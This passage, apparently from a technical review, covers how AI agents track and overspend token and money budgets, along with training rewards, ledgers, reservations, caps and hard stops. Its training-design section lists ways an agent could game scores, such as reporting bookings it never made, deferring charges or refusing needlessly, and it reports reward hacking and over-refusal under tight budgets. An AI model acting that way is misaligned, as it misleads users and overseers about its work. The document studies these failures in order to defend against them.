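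The budget is also advisory, and Claude may exceed it to avoid stopping partway through an action. A developer who needs a firm limit has to add one, such as a spending cap for the session. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) explains how to set this cap.

A countdown can also make a model stop too soon. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Task budgets* warns that if the budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding, Claude may refuse the task, cut it down drastically or stop with a partial result. Refusing can be the right response to an impossible budget, as in the travel benchmark described earlier. But if the developer guessed the budget without measuring similar tasks, the agent may turn down work that the user would have paid for. Anthropic recommends first running typical tasks without a budget, then setting the initial budget near the top of the range of tokens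 they use.

### When the number itself is wrong

Showing an agent its remaining budget can mislead it if the underlying count is wrong. Suppose a developer sets a task budget of 128,000 tokens, and the agent has used 45,000. If the developer's software reports 83,000 remaining but also resends the full conversation, Anthropic's system counts the 45,000 again. The model is then shown about 38,000 tokens left and starts to wrap up, even though it really has 83,000.

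The opposite error can happen when the developer's software replaces the old conversation with a summary. Anthropic's system can't count the removed text, so the countdown restarts near 128,000 unless the developer passes on the remaining amount. But updating the figure on every request can raise the bill, because each change stops the model from reusing cached text that contains the old figure.

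External budgets have the same weakness. If the agent that tried to scan DN42 had been shown a remaining budget based on its AWS bill, it would still have seen nearly all its money left, because the bill was delayed.

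## Can budget-keeping be trained into a model?

Training can make a model better at keeping to a budget, but not fully reliable. Small models trained with a penalty for going over budget finish more tasks within a stated budget, including at budgets that weren't used in training. Training a model to predict how much of its budget it will need has worked less well, and that skill carries over poorly to new tasks.

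Researchers mainly use two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, such as correct forecasts. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely.

### Why a score for each step isn't enough

If a trainer gave an agent one point for each purchase under $400, the agent would earn full marks on the trip in the first section and still finish $35 over budget. The trainer has to score the whole sequence of purchases instead.

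The software also has to include the remaining budget in the model's input after each step. Suppose two runs reach the same page, where the last room needed for the trip costs $120. An agent with $500 left should book it, while one with $20 left should look for something cheaper or stop. If nothing in the input distinguishes the two runs, the model can't learn to treat them differently.

Scoring whole runs slows learning. An agent that overspends after 30 steps gets one low score, and the usual training methods apply it to every step, including the sensible ones. The model needs many runs to learn which steps caused the overspending.

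### What to maximise

Let C be the total cost of a run, B its budget and δ the share of runs that may overspend. The trainer wants to

maximise the chance of success, subject to P(C > B) ≤ δ

Training methods usually need a single score per run, so trainers often turn the limit into a penalty. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, gives the general form, in which the model maximises the average of

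R − λ × C

Here R is the reward for the task and λ is the penalty per unit of cost. A constant λ encourages the model to spend less, but it adds no extra penalty for exceeding a particular budget. If success is worth 1 and λ is 0.0005 per dollar, a successful trip scores 0.505 if it costs $990 and 0.4825 if it costs $1,035. The scores are almost equal, although only the cheaper trip fits a $1,000 budget.

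Limiting an agent's average cost doesn't keep each run within budget. If half of its runs cost $50 and half cost $150, the average is $100, but half the runs exceed a $100 budget. Early theory on constrained decision-making mostly limited the average. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) describes how later work made the remaining budget an input. An agent that can see it has spent $95 of its $100 can stop before the run costs $150. But that later work still limited average cost, so an agent could see that it was about to overspend and have no reason to stop. A separate line of research limits the probability of overspending.

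Pooling runs with different budgets creates a similar loophole. If half the runs have tight budgets and half have generous ones, an agent can overspend on 20% of the tight-budget runs and none of the rest, and still meet a limit of 10% of runs overall. Lamb and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for each budget. Within one budget, the agent can still concentrate its overspending on the hardest tasks.

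### Comparing rewards for keeping to a budget

Lamb and colleagues trained two small open models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, mainly on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. They limited the agent's steps, its calls to the apps or the tokens it wrote, and trained a separate version of the model for each kind of limit. The agent saw its total and remaining budget every turn.

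Before this training, showing the models their budget didn't help enough. With 36 steps, the larger model finished only 37% of tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%. Training that rewarded only success improved those results, but the model used similar amounts whatever its budget. *Engagement Process* (2026) reports a similar problem in mathematics, where models trained only to answer correctly reached 77–81% accuracy but did not necessarily adapt to a time limit.

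The researchers compared eleven training objectives. The table shows how six of them would score four possible runs. The last column gives each objective's average gap from the best objective at each budget, in percentage points of tasks finished within budget.

| Rule | Success, 80% of budget used | Failure, 80% used | Success, 150% used | Failure, 150% used | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
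| Zero for any overspending | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Minus one for any overspending | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 6.0 |
| Charge for everything used | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 3.8 |
| Mild charge for the excess | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 14.0 |
| Steeper charge for the excess | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | −0.46 | 3.8 |
| Mild charge plus an adjustable penalty (at its maximum) | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 2.9 |

The mild penalty did worst, probably because a success that used 150% of the budget still scored 0.75. A score of minus one generally produced the fewest overspent runs, but the model finished fewer tasks, perhaps because it hesitated near the limit. That may suit a user who would rather have an unfinished job than an unexpected bill. Most comparisons used only one training run per objective, so the small differences among the best four don't establish a ranking.

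The adjustable penalty starts at zero. It rises when the model exceeds a given budget more often than the trainer allows, and falls when the model exceeds it less often. Lamb and colleagues cap the penalty so that a success that goes over budget never scores below a failure that stays within it. The penalty can therefore reach its maximum while the model is still going over budget too often.

The mild penalty helps at the start of training. The model attempts each task eight times, and training compares each attempt's score with the average of the eight. Under the first rule, which gives zero to any attempt that overspends, two successes within budget and six overspends average 0.25, so training favours the two successes. If all eight overspend, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from them. The mild penalty grows with the excess, so an attempt that went 10% over still scores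 higher than one that went 60% over.

Training worked better when runs that passed their limit continued and scored zero than when the software stopped every run at its limit. The average gap was 3.3 points with the zero score and 7.6 with the cutoff. An agent that the software always stops gets no practice at stopping itself, so its perfect record in training is weak evidence of what it would do without the cutoff.

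The trained models also combined more app calls into each step when they had fewer steps. They made about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of ten steps, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 with a budget of 32. The model trained only for success made about one call per step, although its instructions also recommended combining calls. Combining calls saves steps but doesn't reduce the number of calls, so a model trained to save one resource may do so by using more of another.

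The gains carried over to harder AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps and to a different set of personal-assistant tasks. However, Lamb and colleagues adapted the second set so the agent could use the same kind of code as before, and tested only step budgets. No training objective made the models comply every time, and they say a strict budget still needs an external cutoff.

Some developers already use similar penalties. According to Lamb and colleagues, Kimi K3's developers used the minus-one rule, and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash's developers penalized all usage.

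### Should leftover budget earn a reward?

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Any Budget*, reward a search agent for leaving searches unused, but only if its answer is correct. The main part of this bonus is

bonus = (B − used) / B for a correct answer, and 0 otherwise

With five searches available, the model earns a bonus of 0.6 for a correct answer after two searches and no bonus for a wrong answer given without searching. The system gives the bonus less weight on questions the model usually gets wrong, which weakens the incentive to rush hard questions.

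One method starts training with a generous search budget that shrinks over time, and the agent sees a running count of its searches. Later, the agent no longer sees the count and is told only its total budget at the start. With five searches allowed, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 43.1% of questions correctly, compared with 40.3% for the best competing method. The gains continued at budgets of six to eight searches, beyond the range used in training.

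The bonus could lead the agent to stop too early. To check this, Sun and colleagues trained a second model without the bonus and compared the two on one benchmark. The model trained with the bonus missed 77 questions that the other got right, and it had searches left on 41 of them. But it correctly answered 417 that the other missed.

The software refused searches beyond the limit, so the experiment tests whether these agents use a small allowance well, not whether they stop by themselves. Counting to five is also far easier than tracking hundreds of purchases and fees, so the experiment doesn't show that agents can generally do without a displayed balance.

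A reward for keeping to a time budget can also encourage a model to use time it doesn't need. *Timely Machine* (2026) trained models to work within time limits, and reinforcement learning produced notably more on-time answers than fine-tuning alone. *AgentTime* (2026) notes that this training rewards models for using the whole time budget. This is reasonable if longer work improves the answer, but an agent could earn the same reward by waiting.

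### Training a model to forecast

The experiments above train agents to use their budgets differently. Lin and colleagues, whose replay tests showed that agents underestimate how many tokens they still need, also tried training models to predict this more accurately. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 794 examples from Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. As in the replay tests, the model had to judge whether a run could still finish and, if so, give a range for the tokens it still needed.

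Fine-tuning raised a model's accuracy on a yes-or-no question about whether a task was possible from 25.5% to about 90%. Much of that gain may have come from learning how to answer. Half the test cases were impossible, so always answering "impossible" would have scored 50%, about twice the model's score before fine-tuning.

The ranges improved less. The untrained model's ranges contained the true figure 10.5% of the time, compared with 47% for the best-known version after both stages of training. Some fine-tuned models exceeded 90% by giving very wide ranges.

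Reinforcement learning helped or hurt depending on which fine-tuned model it started from:

| Starting model | Ranges that were right, before → after | Typical error of the range's midpoint, before → after | Reward, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ranges of ±30% | 37.4% → 46.8% | 53.9% → 28.2% | 0.210 → 0.264 |
| Trained on ranges of ±100 tokens | 52.6% → 13.2% | 42.9% → 177.6% | 0.095 → 0.126 |

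In the second row, the model earned more reward while its forecasts became much worse. Like the scoring rule in the replay tests, the reward favoured narrow ranges, so a few hits with narrow ranges could outweigh many with wide ones.

Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning failed. The model either answered "impossible" every time or gave answers in an invalid format. A correct "impossible" earned a small, dependable reward, while a range earned a reward only if it contained the true figure, so the untrained model was rarely rewarded for giving a range.

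Results on other tasks were mixed. After separate training on each task, the models' ranges contained the true figure 78.5% of the time for costs in the warehouse simulation and 56.7% of the time for web searches, but never for software repairs. Models tested on a task they hadn't trained on kept only 17–36% of their reward. Even those percentages overstate how much of the skill transferred, because in two of the three transfers none of the ranges contained the true figure.

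In the personal-assistant tasks, by contrast, the trained agents' budget-keeping did carry over. This may be because habits such as combining calls or finishing early when little of the budget is left work in many tasks, while the number of tokens a puzzle needs depends on the puzzle.

### Careful with coloured balls, careless with code

*ALLOCBENCH* (Wang and Xu, 2026) shows the transfer problem in how agents spend a budget rather than how they forecast it. Each session presents 60 problems of eight types, and the agent may build at most three tools. A tool earns a point for the current problem and every later one of the same type. Three common types make up about 85% of the problems, so it is usually better to wait until a type repeats before building a tool for it.

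The same choice comes in several versions. In the simplest, the agent sees coloured balls and decides which colours to keep. In another, it sees maths problems and claims a type without writing any code. In a third, it must write code to claim a type, but nobody checks the code. Claude Opus 4.8 claimed a type on its first appearance in 4% of its choices with balls and 0% with maths problems, but 92% when it had to write code. GPT-5.6 Sol waited more often in the third version, but committed immediately every time in a fourth version that required working scripts.

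Wang and Xu then trained an open 14-billion-parameter coding model on the ball version. First-sight choices fell from 74% to 6% and stayed rare when coins or arrows replaced the balls. But the benefit disappeared on maths problems, even before the model had to write code.

| Version | Share of best possible score before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured balls | 74.8% | 79.6% |
| Maths problems, no code | 49.2% | 34.8% |
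| Maths problems, code required | 61.2% | 41.7% |

Wang and Xu attribute the fall in the last row to the model's trouble producing code, not to worse timing. The experiment covers only one trained model. During training, part of the system also had access to the true frequency of each type, which a real trainer might not know.

First-sight choices are also an imperfect measure of poor budgeting, because an agent that committed immediately could have been making a reasonable guess. The agents weren't told how common each type was. Wang and Xu calculate that if every mix of frequencies is equally likely, waiting for a second appearance earns 37.0 points on average and committing immediately earns 36.7. Waiting is much better in this benchmark, at 43.0 points to 34.6, partly because the researchers made sure that a rare type appeared early.

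A variation that deducts points for each claim avoids some of this ambiguity. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost up to 24 points per claim, so much that the best strategy was to claim almost nothing. When it had to write code, Haiku used nearly all of its five available claims at the first opportunity and ended 68.5 points down on average. It waited longer with coloured balls, but still ended 61.8 points down. Better timing helped little because Haiku kept making claims that were worth less than the points they deducted.

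Wang and Xu suggest that coding models behave this way because developers train them on unrelated problems and score each one separately. Such training never rewards a model for saving a tool slot for a later problem. Wang and Xu haven't tested this explanation, but it suggests developers should sometimes make one budget cover several related jobs.

### A proposed training design

The following design is an untested proposal. It uses simulated travel booking, where the software sets every price and failure in advance and can therefore calculate the cheapest way to finish. Budgets range from slightly below that amount to 50% above it. Each task includes one or more of these complications:

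- **Hidden fees.** A $220 ticket costs $235 at checkout. The seller's terms mention the fee, so an agent that reads them can include it in its plan.
- **Retries.** A payment call times out, but the payment may have gone through. The agent should check the account before paying again.
- **Restarts.** The software clears the conversation halfway through. The agent has to recover its position from its files and the account, which Lobstar Wilde failed to do.
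- **Shared budgets.** Another buyer spends from the same account. Either buyer can reserve money for a later purchase.

Training would begin with worked examples because reinforcement learning alone collapsed in the Sokoban experiment. During reinforcement learning, the simulator would let runs continue past their budgets so the model could learn from overspending. Some budgets would cover a week of bookings instead of a single trip.

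| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Finishes within budget | 1 |
| Refuses an impossible task before buying anything | 1 |
| Attempts an impossible task but stays within budget | 0 |
| Refuses or abandons a possible task | −0.5 |
| Overspends, whether or not it finishes | −5 |

The penalty for overspending has to be large. Suppose an agent has a chance p of finishing a possible task within budget and will otherwise overspend. With a penalty of P, continuing scores better than giving up when

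p > (P − 0.5) / (P + 1)

If the penalty P were 1, the agent would do better to continue even with a 26% chance of staying within budget. With P at 5, continuing is the better choice only if that chance is above 75%. A larger penalty would make the agent more careful, but might also make it abandon more tasks it could have finished.

The share of impossible tasks matters too. If half are impossible, an agent that refuses everything averages 0.25, while one that attempts everything, finishes 60% of the possible tasks and never overspends averages 0.20. If only a fifth are impossible, the agent that refuses everything averages −0.20 and the other averages 0.32. A trainer who wants to avoid the "impossible" collapse should therefore keep impossible tasks in the minority.

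An agent could still find ways to earn each score without doing what the user wants:

| What the score measures | How an agent could game it | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Book a cheap hotel in the wrong city, or report a booking it never made | Check every booking against the request and the seller's records |
| Overspending | Choose "pay later" so that the charge arrives after the run ends, or use up a resource that nobody counts | Charge each commitment when the agent makes it, and record every resource |
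| Needless refusal | Waste money until the task is impossible, then refuse, or keep searching so that it never formally gives up | Judge whether the task was possible at the start, and count running out of time as giving up |

A model can also game the complications. If the hidden fee is always $15, the model can add $15 to every price without reading the terms, so the fees need to vary. An agent that shares a budget with another buyer could reserve the whole account at the start and leave the other buyer with nothing, so the trainer should score both buyers' tasks together.

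To check whether the model had learned more than these particular tricks, the trainer could leave one complication out of training and use it only in the final test. The trainer could also test the model on renting cloud servers, where the prices, fees and delays are different.

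## How can these failures be detected and stopped?

Developers can find many resource accounting failures before release by testing agents on whole tasks under changing conditions. Once an agent is in use, a ledger kept outside the model can prevent it from using more than its budget, provided that the ledger accounts for the most each action could use. Stopping an agent safely is harder, because a limit that blocks the next action doesn't undo the earlier ones.

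### Testing whole tasks

Testing each action separately would miss the overspending on the trip in the first section, because each purchase is acceptable on its own. Simulating blockchain payments one at a time has the same problem. *Sapien* (2026), which introduces a policy language for agents, argues that the actions an agent is allowed to take must depend on what it has already done and seen. A test therefore has to run the whole task and record every charge.

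A test also has to check more than the final answer. *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) gave agents travel-planning tasks in which different combinations of tools led to the same answer at different costs. On five-step tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 94% of the time but took the cheapest route only 60% of the time. The researchers could also change the tools' costs unannounced partway through a task. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5 took the cheapest route less than 75% of the time when costs stayed fixed and about 35% of the time when they changed. These are 2025 models, and an agent can miss the cheapest route and still stay within a budget, but the drop is a good reason to include cost changes in a test.

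Complications like those in the training design can also serve as tests. Here is how a developer might apply them to the same $1,035 trip, with a budget of $1,050 unless the table gives another figure:

| Change | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the budget | Run the trip with $1,034, then with $1,035 | Refuse before buying anything, then finish |
| Raise a fee midway | The $45 fee becomes $75 after the agent books the hotel | Notice that $280 no longer covers the remaining $295 |
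| Force a retry | The ticket purchase succeeds, but the reply never arrives | Check the account before paying again |
| Restart the session | The software clears the conversation after the hotel booking | Recover the $770 already spent |
| Run workers in parallel | Separate workers buy the hotel and the ticket at the same moment | Leave enough for the fee |

Researchers already inject faults like these into agent tests. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses 30% timeouts, 25% server errors and 20% rate-limit refusals, and the rest are network failures and damaged replies. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) lets testers choose a profile of faults. A test of spending needs timeouts both before and after the seller takes the money, because an agent that always retries will handle only the first kind correctly.

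One run without a failure is weak evidence that an agent is reliable, because the agent may take different steps next time. If n independent runs show no failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. Thirty clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 10%, and a developer needs about 300 clean runs to rule out a rate of 1%.

### What to check after every step

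The test software should check two conditions throughout the run, not just at the end:

spent + reserved ≤ budget

spent + reserved + cost of finishing or undoing the work ≤ budget

"Reserved" means money set aside for actions already in progress. The last term in the second condition is R_t from the first section.

The second condition implies the first, but checking them separately is still useful. A ledger can enforce the first without any information about the task. The second depends on future resource use, which is known in a simulator but has to be estimated in a live system. If only the second fails, the ledger works but the agent has started something it lacks the resources to end properly. The tester should also count the opposite mistake, in which the agent refuses or abandons a task while both conditions hold.

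### Reserve the maximum, then settle

OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) shows how a ledger can enforce the first condition for model calls:

1. Before each call, the software works out the most it could cost.
2. If spent + reserved + this maximum is within the budget, the software reserves the maximum. Otherwise it refuses the call.
3. The model runs.
4. The software records the actual cost and releases the rest of the reservation.

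The worked example gives a support ticket a budget of $0.02. With invented prices, a reply uses 1,200 input tokens at up to $8 per million and at most 250 output tokens at $20 per million, so it can cost up to

(1,200 × $8 + 250 × $20) / 1,000,000 = $0.0146

The reply actually costs $0.01, so the ledger releases the remaining $0.0046 it had reserved, leaving $0.01 available. The software refuses another call because the reply could cost as much as $0.0146, although a reply that cost the same as the first would have fitted exactly. The ledger avoids overspending, but it sometimes refuses calls the budget could have covered.

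How often that happens depends on how closely the reservation matches the actual cost. Khan built a similar ledger and found that its default estimate averaged 6.2 times the actual cost. In one trial with 40 small jobs and a $0.05 budget, the ledger allowed 22 jobs, which cost $0.0404 in total. At the average cost of those jobs, the unspent money would have covered about five more. Asking the provider for an exact token count cut the reservation to 1.0–1.1 times the actual cost, but added about one to two seconds to each call.

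The guarantee fails if the supposed maximum is too low. Khan warns that with some reasoning models, users are charged for hidden tokens that the output limit doesn't cover. OpenAI's controller also leaves out charges for web searches and other hosted tools, so an agent that searches a lot could exceed its budget while the ledger shows money left.

### Two sub-agents and $60

Reservations matter most when several workers share a budget. Suppose two sub-agents share the last $60, and each wants to make a $50 purchase.

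| Event | Without reservations | With reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent A checks the budget | It sees $60 | It sees $60 and reserves $50 |
| Sub-agent B checks the budget | It sees $60 | It sees $10, so the ledger refuses its purchase |
| Purchases go through | A and B each pay $50 | A pays $50 |
| Result | $40 over budget | $10 left |

The ledger has to check the balance and make the reservation in one indivisible operation. If B reads the balance after A reads it but before A reserves anything, both purchases pass again. The record can also end up wrong. If both sub-agents read "$0 spent", add $50 and save the result, the ledger will show $50 after they have spent $100. A lock, which lets only one worker use the ledger at a time, prevents this within a single program. Workers in separate programs need a shared database that provides the same protection.

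Microsoft found a version of this bug in TokenOps, its system for controlling what agents spend. A research agent and a summarizing agent were supposed to share $2, but each kept its own count starting from zero, so together they could spend $4. The system had passed every test despite the bug, which the developers fixed by moving the count into one shared ledger. By default, though, each agent still checks a local copy of the total, which is faster but can be slightly out of date. A developer who needs a firm limit should use the strict setting, which reads the shared ledger before every call.

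Khan measured the race with three workers making one model call each. Every call cost 23 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent.

| How the workers shared the budget | Budget | Calls allowed | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared count with no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| A lock, with 31 units reserved per call | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| A separate third for each worker | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| A separate third for each worker | 100 | 3 | 69 |

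The unlocked version overspent in all 30 trials, and the others never did. The trials were nearly identical, so they demonstrate the mechanism but can't be used to estimate how often it happens in practice. With a budget of 60 units, both safe methods refused a second call, even though two calls would have cost only 46. If the second worker had waited for the first call to settle, 37 units would have been free, enough for its reservation of 31. Workers can therefore complete more work if the ledger makes them queue instead of refusing them immediately.

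Khan also wrote a version in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects code that gives the same budget to two workers. This check controls spending no better than a correct lock, but a developer can't forget to use it.

### Why a cap can overshoot

Many caps check whether spending so far has reached the limit, but don't include the cost of the call about to start. The last call can then cross the limit. If each call costs at most m, up to k calls run at once and the budget is B, then

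final spending < B + k × m

*GateTruth* (2026), a benchmark for chip-design agents, checks budgets only between calls, so a call can exceed the budget before the next check. The documentation for liter-llm, a library for calling models, describes even its "hard" limit as best-effort, since several calls in progress can together exceed it.

In a demonstration by Avilla, a session with a $0.10 cap stopped at $0.12. Bartak (2026), in *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?*, reports a small experiment by the software company Orbyt Labs in which runs with a one-cent ceiling stopped only after their estimated usage reached about $0.48 and $0.40. The company's protocol had wrongly described the ceiling as a reservation system. The figures are estimates of subscription usage, not invoices. Usage reached 48 times the ceiling partly because the ceiling was so small, and the same excess would be less than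 5% of a $10 budget.

Khan tested five existing tools on an agent stuck in a retry loop, and all five let it overspend in every trial. Two checked the cost after each call. The other three, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, limited the number of steps or turns, which controls spending poorly when some steps cost far more than others. In another test, such limits allowed overshoots of up to 1,395% of the budget.

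Caps enforced by the provider can react more slowly. Stephen and Babar (2026), in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, say that Google's project caps have a delay of about ten minutes and that users pay for any excess. At the rate of the financial company's runaway agent described earlier, ten minutes would cost more than $8,000. According to *Manage spend cap budgets*, Google Cloud's caps let requests in progress finish and don't pause ongoing charges for computing and storage, so a cap like this would not have switched off the five servers in the DN42 case.

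### When nobody knows whether a payment went through

A ledger also needs a rule for lost replies. If it releases the reservation for a payment that went through, the agent can spend the same money twice. OpenAI's controller therefore keeps the reservation and blocks the rest of the run. *Agent libOS* similarly marks the result as unknown and doesn't repeat the action. After a restart, it can check the outcome with the provider if the provider supports this.

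A common protection is to give each action a unique identifier, so that the service can detect a repeated request and doesn't carry it out again. Engineers call this idempotency. It prevents double payment, but the agent may still lack information on whether it has paid.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested the difference by replaying recorded agent actions while deliberately crashing the software or sending requests twice. Simple systems repeated the action in 117 of 200 trials, and the full system in none. Xu then kept the identifiers but switched off the part that checks what happened after a crash. The software still repeated no actions, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, it couldn't determine whether the action had taken effect. A spending agent in that position wouldn't be able to determine whether $50 was gone or still available.

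Xu's full system resolved all of those cases, but it ran at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest version. It also left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when faults interfered with saving its records. Xu built both the systems and the simulated service they acted on, so the results show how the mechanisms behave but don't measure how often real services lose replies.

### Limits per step, task and day

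A ledger can enforce several limits at once, each of which misses something that another can stop.

| Limit | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| $100 per purchase | One very expensive purchase | Fifty purchases of $90 |
| $500 per task | A loop within one task | Twenty tasks that spend $450 each |
| $2,000 per day | A burst of tasks | An agent that wastes $1,500 every day |
| Repeated-call detection | The same failing call, over and over | A loop in which each request is slightly different |

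AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends limits per reasoning cycle, task and day, all checked before a call. It places them outside the agent's own loop so that manipulating the agent's instructions can't bypass the limits. AWS also recommends slowing agents down as they approach a daily limit and completely cutting off only runaway sessions. Slowing down suits heavy but legitimate use, although it can make an agent miss a deadline.

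Time limits need a clear definition too. Docker counts only the time its agents spend working, so that a session doesn't expire while the user is reading. That is a sensible way to control use, but it doesn't ensure that an agent finishes by a set time, such as 3 p.m.

TokenOps combines ten rules. At about 80% of the budget, it switches the agent to a cheaper model and tells it to answer from what it already has. If the next call might not fit in the remaining budget, TokenOps lowers the output limit or stops the run. If the agent keeps repeating an action and getting the same result, TokenOps first sends a correction and stops the run only if the repetition continues. Comparing results as well as actions avoids some false alarms, since an agent that checks a delivery every hour will eventually get a different answer. But an agent waiting for a slow job may receive "still running" twenty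 times and look stuck when it isn't.

In 27 test runs, Microsoft's rules cut the average cost from $0.068 to $0.014 and raised the share of runs that finished within the cap from 67% to 96%. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small, and a run can finish within the cap and still give a wrong answer. Microsoft hasn't yet measured how often TokenOps stops a run that should have continued.

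Spending rules can raise false alarms by blocking requests that a user's task needs. *APEX* (2026), which tests spending rules for agents that pay for online services, reports that the rules cut spending by 27.3% and that 52.8% of requests succeeded. The paper attributes the low success rate to deliberate blocking of over-budget requests. These figures don't show how many of the blocked requests were false alarms, which a developer would also want to know.

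### Comparing the ledger with the bill

A ledger can be consistent and still wrong, because it often relies on estimated prices. Anthropic warns that the cost figures in its software for building agents can drift from the real bill when prices change or the software doesn't recognise a model. The operator therefore needs to compare the ledger with an outside record, which accountants call reconciliation.

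Suppose the ledger shows $740 spent and $50 reserved for a purchase whose reply never arrived.

- If the bill shows $790 and lists the purchase, the payment went through, and the ledger can record it as spent.
- If the bill shows $740, the payment may have failed or may not have appeared yet. The ledger should keep the reservation until the seller confirms.
- If the bill shows $815, at least $25 is unexplained. The operator should pause new spending and look for a missing fee or another user of the account.

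Google Cloud says that actual costs usually appear within a day but can take longer. Reconciling the ledger with those costs can correct it, but this is too slow to replace checks before each action.

A blockchain wallet is much quicker to check. Before each payment, the software can compare the wallet's balance with the starting balance plus everything received, minus everything sent and paid in fees. If Lobstar Wilde's new ledger had started with no LOBSTAR after the restart, this check would have revealed, before the purchase, 52 million tokens missing from the ledger.

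### What a hard stop leaves behind

The main objection to hard limits is that they can stop an agent halfway through a task it can't undo. tianpan.co's *The Budget Cap That Fires After the Action Already Shipped* describes a cap that correctly blocks further model calls after the agent has booked a flight and emailed the customer. Many systems check the budget only between model calls, so if the model requests three actions at once, all three can run before the next check.

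Because an action that uses few resources can still do serious harm, the article proposes a separate budget for irreversible actions. An agent could no longer send an external email after using 80% of its tokens, but could still run a harmless search after using 99%. The separation makes sense, but this rule could leave a task half-finished. If the email is the last step of a booking the user has already paid for, blocking it makes things worse. It would be better to check whether the budget left after an irreversible action would be enough to finish the task or reach another acceptable ending.

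An agent needs a reserve for cleanup that ordinary steps can't use. The reserve has to include tokens as well as money, since an agent with $230 of travel money but no tokens can't cancel anything. Suppose cancelling two bookings and confirming the results takes four model calls, and each call reads 136,000 tokens, the median in everyday coding work. Cleanup then needs 544,000 tokens, so an agent with a budget of 2 million should stop ordinary work at about 1.46 million. The developer could shrink this reserve by having ordinary software store each booking's cancellation details and make the cancellations without the model.

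Saving an agent's progress means less work is wasted when it is stopped. In Avilla's demonstration, the agent had made 11 tool calls and written none of its report when it reached the $0.10 cap. The session kept its files and conversation, and after Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent finished at a total cost of $1.83. But an agent booking travel may miss a hotel's deadline for free cancellation if it has to wait until morning for a larger budget.

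The software can ask a person to decide, as long as it asks before the reserve runs out. An agent's prediction that it will fail, discussed earlier, could trigger the request sooner. A useful request would include how much the agent has spent ($770), how much more it needs to finish ($265), how long it can cancel for free (until 6 p.m.), and what will happen if nobody answers.

The person should normally raise the cap instead of removing it. If somebody lifts a cap by hand on Google Cloud, it won't trigger again that month unless they also increase the amount. In the system Avilla describes, once somebody removes a session's cap, that session can never have another.
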